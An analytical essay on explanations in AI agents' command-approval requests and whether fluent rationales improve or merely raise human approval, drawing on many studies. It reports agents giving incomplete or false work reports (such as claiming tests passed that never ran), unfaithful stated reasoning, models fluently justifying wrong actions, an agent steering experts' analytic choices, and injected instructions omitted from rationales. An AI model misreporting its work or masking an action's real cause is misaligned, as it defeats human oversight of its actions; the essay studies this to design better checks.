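A fifth kind of text explains why the system is asking for permission. In the post *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, a Cursor user describes an agent that was trying to check the load on a server. The approval request gave the reason as "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50", which the user took for a badly written explanation of the command. A respondent pointed out that this was Cursor's reason for asking permission, and that the command's purpose was already at the top of the request.

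The user's suggested replacements also mix kinds of explanation. "Migrating database tables into MySQL" describes an effect. "Checking server load as you requested" gives a purpose and adds a claim that the user authorised it. It is worth the user checking that claim against their own messages, because an agent that had misread the request would probably still write "as you requested".

### Why people want explanations

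Many people can judge an agent's proposed action only if it is explained in natural language. Someone who has never opened a terminal learns almost nothing from `find . -name "*.pdf" -mtime +365 -delete`, but they can understand "Deletes every PDF in this folder and its subfolders that hasn't changed for more than a year", and they may remember that their old tax returns are in there.

Experts need some explanation too, because a command doesn't show its purpose. An agent might propose `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` to clear away a crashed server or to free the port for a new program. If it explains that it is freeing port 3000 to start the app, the user can object that another project is still using the port. A stated purpose can also reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, this was developers' most common reason for intervening.

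Users ask for this information. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a Cursor user asked for a note connecting each command to the agent's current task, and a description of what success and common failures would look like. The user expected this to improve safety and teach them unfamiliar tools, and expected to rely more on the agent's terminal work once they no longer had to approve "opaque one-liners".

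Both posts are evidence that people want explanations, but they don't show that explanations help people make better decisions. The user predicted greater reliance, which would be an improvement only if the explanations were usually right.

### How often explanations of commands are right

*Bash-Commenter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small AI model trained to describe commands for Bash, a widely used shell. Twenty-four people with more than five years of Bash experience rated its descriptions and those of other systems from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written each one. The table shows the share of descriptions rated 3 or 4, with the share rated 4 in brackets.

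| Model | What it described | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash-Commenter | 200 single-line commands | 79.5% (54.5%) | 82.0% (53.0%) |
| Bash-Commenter | 100 scripts | 73% (31%) | 71% (29%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 scripts | 69% (28%) | 69% (28%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 scripts | 66% (27%) | 69% (26%) |

About one in five descriptions of single-line commands, and at least one in four descriptions of scripts, got a low rating for correctness. Current products probably do better, because GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025 and Bash-Commenter is built on an even older model with only eight billion parameters. The raters also didn't score the two general models on single-line commands, which are more common than scripts in approval requests.

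The kinds of error may be more informative than the rates. Two experts sorted 100 of Bash-Commenter's incorrect descriptions by their main fault. For single-line commands, 38% left out what an option did and another 16% left out other important details. For scripts, the corresponding figures were 18% and 34%. Only 8% of the faulty descriptions of commands and 6% of those of scripts invented something that wasn't there. (Yu and colleagues took 50 descriptions of each type from those with low ratings, but their published ratings include only 41 and 27 such descriptions, so it isn't clear where the rest came from.)

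Omissions are a serious problem for approval because a reader who depends on the explanation can't notice them. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 described a command without mentioning `-print0` and `xargs -0`, options that together keep filenames with spaces intact. Suppose a command finds files whose names begin with "old" and deletes them. Without those options, it would split `old report.txt` into two names and could delete a different file called `report.txt`. The explanation "Deletes all files whose names begin with 'old'" would sound right with or without the options, even though it would be false without them.

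Readers can't judge whether a description is correct by how well it is written either. The raters also scored how natural each description sounded. Of Bash-Commenter's 200 descriptions of single-line commands, 41 got low ratings for correctness but only 22 got low ratings for naturalness, so at least 19 read well but were wrong in some important respect.

Readable wording can also add information that isn't in the command. Yu and colleagues give two descriptions of a command that searches log files for errors: it extracts "the 1st and 5th columns", or it extracts the columns with the timestamp and error message. Most people would prefer the second, but they would have to look at the log files to check whether it is correct.

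### Omissions in agents' own reports

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted omissions in the short explanations that agents write for approval requests. The closest measurements are of the reports coding agents write after they finish. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 sessions with real developers. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

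The omissions are less serious than that figure suggests. The median session had 59 actions, many of them presumably routine, and users don't want a report that lists every file the agent opened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't measure how many of the omitted actions mattered to the user.

More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of its actions (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because it sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing. But the result suggests that an agent's account of its work partly describes what it had planned to do.

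*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims in 435 reports against the agents' records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. An explanation in an approval request is much shorter, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. But the agent writes it before the action has run, so it hasn't seen the result.

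### When the explanation repeats the mistake

An explanation can be wrong for the same reason as the action. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said that "this ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. But the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

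The agent was wrong about what the routine did, and both the code and the explanation followed from that error. A person who read the explanation before approving the edit would have found it clear and consistent with their request, but nothing in it would have led them to the fault.

Explanations are more useful when the agent makes a slip, such as the stray `~/` or the dropped equals sign in earlier examples, because the action then doesn't match the stated intention. If the agent acts on a false belief, the explanation and the action agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

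Misunderstandings about where something belongs are especially hard to spot. In another case from Yang and colleagues, the user wanted an agent to update a pull request that came from a contributor's copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to the main copy instead of the contributor's. If it had asked for approval first, it would presumably have described the push as updating the pull request. The user would have needed to know which copy the pull request was tracking to catch the error, and that description would have given them no reason to check.

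Even a detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that the agent has understood the task. A reviewer can learn much more from an explanation that sounds wrong than from one that sounds right.

### Who writes the explanation

The acting agent is in the best position to explain how a command relates to the task, because it has seen the user's request, the earlier steps and any files it opened. But it is also the most likely to repeat its own mistake in its explanation. If an attacker has manipulated the agent through a file or web page, the explanation may be affected too. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode avoids part of this problem because Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads.

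A second model that sees only the command doesn't repeat the agent's misreading of the request. *RACONTEUR* takes this approach, adding passages from the command's documentation so that the model can also explain a company's private tools. The paper gives two similar-looking commands that both open a network connection and redirect input and output through it. One checks whether a server is healthy, while the other gives a remote machine control of the shell, and the explanation correctly identifies this.

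But a model given only the command has to guess its purpose, and without the Makefile it would describe `make clean && make` the same way in both workspaces.

The respondent to the request for an "Explain" button suggested two workarounds. The user can paste the command into a separate chat, where the model hasn't seen the task, or ask the agent that wrote the command to explain it before requesting approval. The separate chat is better for finding out what an option does, while the agent is better for finding out why it proposed the command.

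A second model may also defend an action simply because someone asks for an explanation, since the request suggests that there was a good reason for the action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three models 20 cases each in which an agent had done something demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fluently justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. Typical explanations recast the error as saving costs or following a forecast. The models are old and the sample is tiny, so the rates may not apply to current products.

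How well the second model finds unfaithful claims depends on what it is given and how it is instructed. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they had it compare each claim with the records, using a list of typical errors, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims as supported by the log. A person checking the same claims accepted only 36%. One claim the person rejected was that all tests had passed, when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

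Fixed templates avoid most of these problems because they contain very few claims. "This command requires approval" is always true when Claude Code displays it, and the agent can't change the wording. A template written for a particular kind of command can be more helpful. OpenAI's Codex lets users attach a written justification to a permission rule, and may show it in the approval request. A team could use this to remind people that every `git push` goes to a shared repository. But the reminder would be the same for a harmless push and a disastrous one, because the team wrote it in advance.

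Because these authors make different mistakes, a reader needs to know who wrote each line. Claude Code's prompt shows the agent's "Run the test suite" and the fixed line about approval on the same screen without labelling either. The Cursor user's confusion over the allowlist message shows how easily people can mistake one kind of line for the other.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Even if an explanation describes the action accurately and gives a purpose that fits the request, the stated reason may not be what led the agent to propose the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that causally mattered and correctly describes how they guided the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that language models are good at producing plausible reasons, but argues that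 this doesn't show they can identify the source of a decision.

Much of the evidence comes from chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure. When researchers add a misleading hint to a question, the model changes its answer to match, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

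*Position* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers change the factor that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent says that it proposed `make clean` because the user asked for a fresh build. Researchers could repeat the session without that request. If the agent still proposed `make clean`, something else must have been enough to cause it, such as a line in the project's README telling agents to clean before every build.

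*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes supported the answer with false premises or with steps that didn't lead to it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic found a related pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning for a given answer instead of reporting the computation that had produced it.

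None of this means that the agent is lying. People do something similar. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a classic 1977 paper in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they preferred one item over another. The participants gave plausible reasons that had little to do with their choices.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. A long plan for a difficult database migration might therefore be fairly informative. The finding gives less support for trusting a one-line justification in an approval request, because the agent can usually choose a command without writing one. *Lie to Me* (2026) also mentions a study in which models' internal reasoning seemed more faithful than their visible output, and an approval request normally shows only that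 output. But the same review notes that different measures of faithfulness can disagree on the same data, and none of these experiments tested approval requests.

For a single action, an unfaithful reason may do no harm. If `make clean` deletes only old build files, it hardly matters whether the agent proposed it because of the user's request or the README. The real reason matters more if the user chooses "don't ask again", expecting the agent to run the command only when they want a fresh build. An agent that was really following the README would run it before every build.

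The actual cause of an action matters most when it is an attacker's instruction. If an agent proposes to download and run a program because of instructions on a web page, it might explain that it is installing a missing component. The component may in fact be missing, and the explanation may fit the task, but it could still omit the web page's instructions, which the user would need to know about.

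## Whether fluent rationales raise approval without improving judgment

An agent may give the same reason for a harmless action and a harmful one. In both Makefile workspaces described earlier, it writes "You asked for a fresh build, so I will clear out the old build files first", so the sentence can't help anyone tell the two actions apart. If the sentence also makes people more likely to approve what the agent proposes, they will be more likely to let it delete their own source code.

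Spelled out, this worry is an argument in four steps:

1. People treat a stated reason as grounds for saying yes, without checking it.
2. Fluent and lengthy reasons make people more confident.
3. Reasons win about as much extra approval for bad proposals as for good ones.
4. Approval therefore rises, but discrimination doesn't.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about bad proposals. If agents wrote noticeably weaker reasons for harmful actions, approval would rise more for good proposals than for bad ones, and discrimination would improve even if people never checked the reasons. If reasons help both kinds of proposal equally, a rationale lowers the threshold for approval without changing d′, which is the reverse of the red warning banner's effect on the threshold.

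### Reasons that people accept without checking

The usual evidence that people don't check reasons is a photocopying experiment. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz describe how researchers approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. The researchers gave some people no reason and told others they were in a rush. The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a copying machine. The psychologists call such an empty reason "placebic", after the placebo pill.

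| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

A favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine. The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Popular accounts of the experiment often leave out the result for large favours. The groups were also small, so the rise from 60% to 93% means that 14 people out of 15 agreed instead of nine.

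A later study, Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1985), casts doubt on the idea that people ignore the content of a reason. It partly replicated the experiment and found that people agreed more often when the reason was something the person asking couldn't help than when it was a matter of preference. They must have taken in the content to make that distinction.

If the original result holds, empty reasons should raise approval most when saying yes seems to have no downside, as with many approval requests. Running `make clean && make` looks like a small favour, and refusing it holds up the user's own work. Deleting a production database looks like a large favour, so an empty reason would probably do little to win approval.

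Phone permissions are a closer comparison. When an iPhone app asks for access to the user's contacts, for example, the developer can add a sentence explaining why. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior*, surveyed 772 smartphone users and found that they were significantly more likely to approve requests with such a sentence, but that its content made no significant difference.

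That fits the first step of the argument well, although people were answering a survey rather than deciding about an app on their own phone. A more charitable reading is that users took the presence of a reason, whatever its content, as a sign of a careful developer. That could be reasonable, since Tan and colleagues found, across 4,400 apps, that developers had written a reason for only about 19% of requests. The same inference would fail with an AI agent, which can attach a reason to every request with almost no effort.

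Explanations that add no useful content also seem to increase people's trust in AI systems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found this effect with such "placebic" explanations.

One reason a rationale's content might not matter is that people hardly read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it most, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

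In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who got that far, 87% did not follow it, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. The researchers had planned to use the instruction to exclude careless participants but had to drop that plan, and they concede that they hid it too well.

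People may skip an explanation when the case is easy and the AI agrees with them. The instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the whole study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. An agent's proposals usually match what the user expects, so users probably read its rationales quickly.

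It is hard to see how a rationale's wording could persuade people who barely read it, unless they skim. People who skim can register a text's length and tone without following what it says.

### Length, tone and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of explanation length. They showed people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only the answer and the model's stated confidence ("I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]").

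In this part of the study, 179 people each judged 40 answers. They were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped people judge, using AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. If ratings follow bell curves, those values correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.14 and 0.25. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that an extra hundred words of reasoning helped.

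People were also much less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". This effect would be useful if tone reflected the models' actual uncertainty, but here the researchers chose the tone. When people read the models' default explanations, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6. The models' own internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the default explanations left out some of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

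*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Their confidence stayed high after the AI was gone.

The pattern has exceptions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people were less confident with an AI's explanation than with passages retrieved from a reference source, whether or not they judged correctly. In the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, people trusted the AI most with the longest explanations but followed it most often with shorter ones.

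Every version in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment was well-written English, so the experiment tested the effect of length and stated certainty but not of fluency. It also measured confidence rather than approval. Someone whose confidence rises from 80% to 85% will make the same decision unless their threshold for approval lies between the two.

The participants also had little means of checking the model's answers. Most didn't know the subjects. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who know their own project might be less swayed by a long explanation.

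### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 expert practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

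The analysts worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had an advisory service for farms, and they had to recommend whether to extend it to everyone or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical choices that the analysts faced on the way:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield for each unit of operating cost
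- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or to compare their levels and adjust for other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which analysts made four choices with an AI agent. A competent analyst could defend either option in each choice. For each analyst, a separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip decided which recommendation it would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

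The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. A coin flip had decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been 50% if the agent had had no influence. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, reports that 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view switched if it disagreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that this rate was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed.

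The agent's assigned preference had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). Yet the coin flips for the analytical choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysts may have been more careful about the conclusion than about the steps that led to it. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated. Cornelißen also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

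Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of their choices. When asked whose recommendation it was, over half credited themselves more than the agent. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

These figures are evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, but not that it led them to make errors. Neither option was wrong, so the trial has no equivalent of an unsafe approval rate and provides no way to calculate d′. Repeating the agent's argument isn't necessarily a failure either, because a person convinced by a good argument would also repeat it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

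The trial also can't separate the effect of the agent's reasons from the effect of its recommendation, because every analyst had an agent that argued for the option it favoured. The agent also wrote the code, so accepting its choice was less work than insisting on another. Some of the 86% may be due to this difference in effort, which would exist without any rationale.

Eleven further analysts did the task without the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. This isn't a fair test of the agent's value, because according to 新智元 the 11 had chosen to work without it, and 55% of 11 is only six people. Still, analysts' habit of going along with the agent, which let a coin toss settle the open questions,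 may also have kept them from making serious mistakes.

IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the 50 participants in the cooperative study were influenced. Expertise seems to have mattered more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Expertise may have mattered more there because the hiring test had wrong answers for an expert to find, while the cooperative's four choices didn't, but with so few people in either study this is a guess.

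### Whether bad proposals gain as much as good ones

Researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong to learn whether rationales raise approval of bad proposals as much as good ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran an influential early test in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve the combined performance of person and AI.

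That study predates today's language models, which write much more persuasive text. The November 2026 experiment by Mishra and colleagues used explanations written by GPT-5.1. Its 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars but weren't dealers. Each looked at 16 advertisements and decided whether the asking prices were reasonable. They saw each car's photographs and specifications along with the AI's verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the verdict.

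The approval bias and discrimination in the table follow from the published rates, with overriding the AI counted as a refusal.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| c | +0.39 | +0.49 |

People made correct decisions about 2.9 percentage points more often with explanations. Mishra and colleagues warn against interpreting this as better judgment. The AI was right three times out of four, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have made them right more often.

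The results in the table don't fully fit this argument, however. Explanations raised agreement with correct advice by 4.7 points and agreement with wrong advice by 2.3, so the estimate of d′ went up slightly. If the decisions were independent, the rise in d′ would be less than one standard error and the rise in c about two, so the evidence for more agreement is stronger than the evidence for better discrimination. The experiment rules out a large improvement in discrimination fairly convincingly, but it can't rule out a small one.

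Another part of the same experiment gave clearer evidence of persuasion. Some participants saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, as well as its overall verdict. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. Yet when the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

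When an approval request shows an agent's rationale above its command, the two agree because the same agent wrote both. They could share a mistake, just as two verdicts from the same model could, but a reader may still take their agreement as confirmation.

In an experiment on student dropout, Spillner and colleagues compared ways of presenting the same explanation. Overall, when the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

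The text version was the most persuasive. In the researchers' model, it multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the interval ran from about 2 to 22. The highlighting, which conveyed the same facts, had no significant effect. Prior experience with AI made a large difference to how people used the text:

| Participants who saw text explanations | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
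|---|---|---|
| New to AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Newcomers followed the text almost as often when it misled them as when it helped. Experienced people were more sceptical of both kinds of answer but distinguished between them to some extent. The comparison is exploratory, and the newcomers might have been just as poor at telling right from wrong suggestions without any text. Newcomers may also be a shrinking group, since more than a billion people use AI as of December 2026.

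Other findings are mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions but explanations added nothing. They also cite a study in which people relied less on an AI specifically when it was wrong, because inconsistencies in its explanations revealed the errors.

Together, the experiments support a weaker version of the third step. Explanations often raise agreement with bad advice as well as good, and they rarely make people much better at telling the two apart. The experiments don't establish that agreement rises equally for both, and it probably doesn't when the flaw in bad advice is visible in the text.

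### When explanations make checking cheaper

The main reply to the argument is that people accept an AI's rationale without checking it more because they are busy than because they are gullible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this view, earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

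Five studies tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. The 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, an explanation made little difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve the maze themselves. When it was hard, an explanation that was easy to check reduced overreliance, because following a drawn route takes far less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also overrelied on the AI less when they could earn more money by being right.

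The same reasoning applies to an approval request. Checking is worth the time if

chance of harm × chance that the check finds it × time the harm would cost > time the check takes

Suppose one in 1,000 commands of a certain kind would destroy ten hours of work, and a check would catch 80% of those. Checking would save an average of about 29 seconds per command. A user who would need two minutes to open the Makefile and read it is right to skip the check. If the approval request linked directly to the lines under "clean", the check might take ten seconds and would be well worth making.

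This calculation also shows how the reply and the original argument can both be right. A rationale that points to something the reader can verify quickly reduces the time needed to check. One that only sounds reassuring lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of harm without making the check any faster. If a user reads "I will clear out the old build files" and now puts the risk at one in 5,000, it is sensible for them to spend no more than about six seconds checking, but the sentence has given them no good reason to believe that estimate.

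A maze is an unusually favourable case because everything needed to judge the route is on the screen, whereas many of the facts that matter to an approver are in other files or on other machines. In the car experiment, people could see the photographs and specifications, but the explanations still did little to improve their judgment. Mishra and colleagues suggest this was because the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict and added no evidence about the car. They cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer.

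Koch describes a study in which explanations that made clear where the AI's reasoning differed from people's own made them more aware of their limits and better at deciding what to delegate. A rationale written to win approval tends to obscure those differences, since it stresses how well the action fits the user's request.

### Where the argument holds for approval requests

The argument is most convincing when the agent would write the same rationale for a harmful action as for a harmless one, and the reader has no easy way to check it. The two Makefiles meet both conditions, as do many cases in which the agent acts on a false belief. In such cases, a rationale can change only how often people approve the action.

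The argument that rationales raise approval without improving judgment is weaker for slips such as the stray `~/`, where the command doesn't match the stated intention. A rationale might help people tell such slips from correct commands if they compare the command with the intention, but Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction suggests that many wouldn't.

Explanations that express doubt when the model's confidence is low are another exception. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data, keeping only the cases in which the explanation's tone matched the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared with answers to which the model gave a low probability. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. The answers they chose were no more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An approver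 doesn't need a better answer, because they can refuse the proposal or ask a question. But hedging won't alert them to a mistake made with high confidence, as may happen when an agent misreads a Makefile.

Even where the argument holds, more approval isn't always bad. With the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 55% of harmful proposals and about 92% of harmless ones. Suppose a rationale shifted their threshold toward approval by 0.10, as the explanations did in the car experiment, and left d′ unchanged. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, people would approve about four more harmful ones and refuse about 140 fewer harmless ones. This is a net benefit if approving a harmful proposal is less than about 35 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is probably true of a mistake the user can undo in a minute, but almost certainly not of a deleted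 repository.

None of these experiments varied an agent's rationale in a real approval request while keeping the proposed action the same. Tan and colleagues varied the reason given in a permission request, but they used a survey with no harmful requests for people to catch. The studies by Bansal, Mishra and Spillner and their colleagues included wrong advice, but participants were answering questions about reviews, cars and students, with nothing of their own at risk. The analysts in Anthropic's trial worked with an agent, but on choices that had no wrong answer.

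A direct test would show people the same harmful and harmless actions with no rationale, with the agent's own rationale, and with an empty one such as "This command is needed for the current step." Researchers would need the empty version to tell whether people were responding to what the agent wrote or only to the presence of a rationale.

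## Combining formats so that claims can be checked

An approval request can show the command, its effects and the agent's rationale on one screen. The designer has to decide which part comes first, which parts appear only after a click, who writes each line, and what to show when the software doesn't know something. Researchers have tested some of these choices, though mostly outside approval requests.

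### What comes first

The user's instruction is a good first line. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed begins by quoting it word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory or on the agent's paraphrase. In the invoice case, the words "summary totals only" are the only reason to refuse.

How much the quotation helps people is unknown, because the experiment added it and the event log to the screen at the same time. The automatic monitor provides indirect evidence, since a reviewer who has forgotten the user's restriction is much like a monitor that can't compare actions with it. When Hossain and colleagues stopped the monitor from making that comparison, it caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

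The next choice is whether the AI's text should come before or after the facts it describes. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews. The researchers asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had written a positive and a negative version of each summary, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

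The summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews influenced people about as much in either order. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, so some may not have noticed how much the summary had swayed them.

Most of this effect came from negative summaries. The published model implies that they moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when shown before the reviews and 0.6 when shown after, while positive summaries moved them by only 0.3 and 0.2. An agent's rationale is nearly always positive, so its position may matter less than the averages suggest. An AI-written warning at the top of the screen could sway people a lot, even when it is wrong. The experiment had no right answers, so it measured how much the summaries influenced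 people but not how well people judged.

Still, it supports a simple order: the user's instruction, the literal action, the effects, and only then anything an AI model wrote to persuade.

### What is one click away

The literal action should stay visible below any summary, because a person who has to click to see the command probably won't catch a slip such as the stray `~/`. A one-line command takes up almost no space, but a long diff or script won't fit, so some of it has to go behind a click, and people may not open it.

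In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), most people did. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each, they saw an AI's verdict, its stated certainty, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use its verdict or call for more research.

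One group got the AI's verdict and certainty without an explanation. Another read why the AI had reached its verdict, with references to the documents. A third read why the AI was more or less certain. In the table, d′ (discrimination) and c (approval bias) are calculated from the published rates, with a call for more research counted as a refusal.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
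|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used a correct verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| c | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.05 |

People read less when they were given explanations, but they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as they did without them. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to specific passages may make flaws easier to spot than the free-standing summaries that misled people in earlier studies. They also warn that a system could quote selectively and that readers of longer documents might not notice.

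The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was one click away.

It does give a good reason to put evidence inside the request. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside pages. Here, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The difference may be partly because these participants were paid to judge eight claims and had time to read. A developer reviewing the hundredth request of the day would surely open fewer documents.

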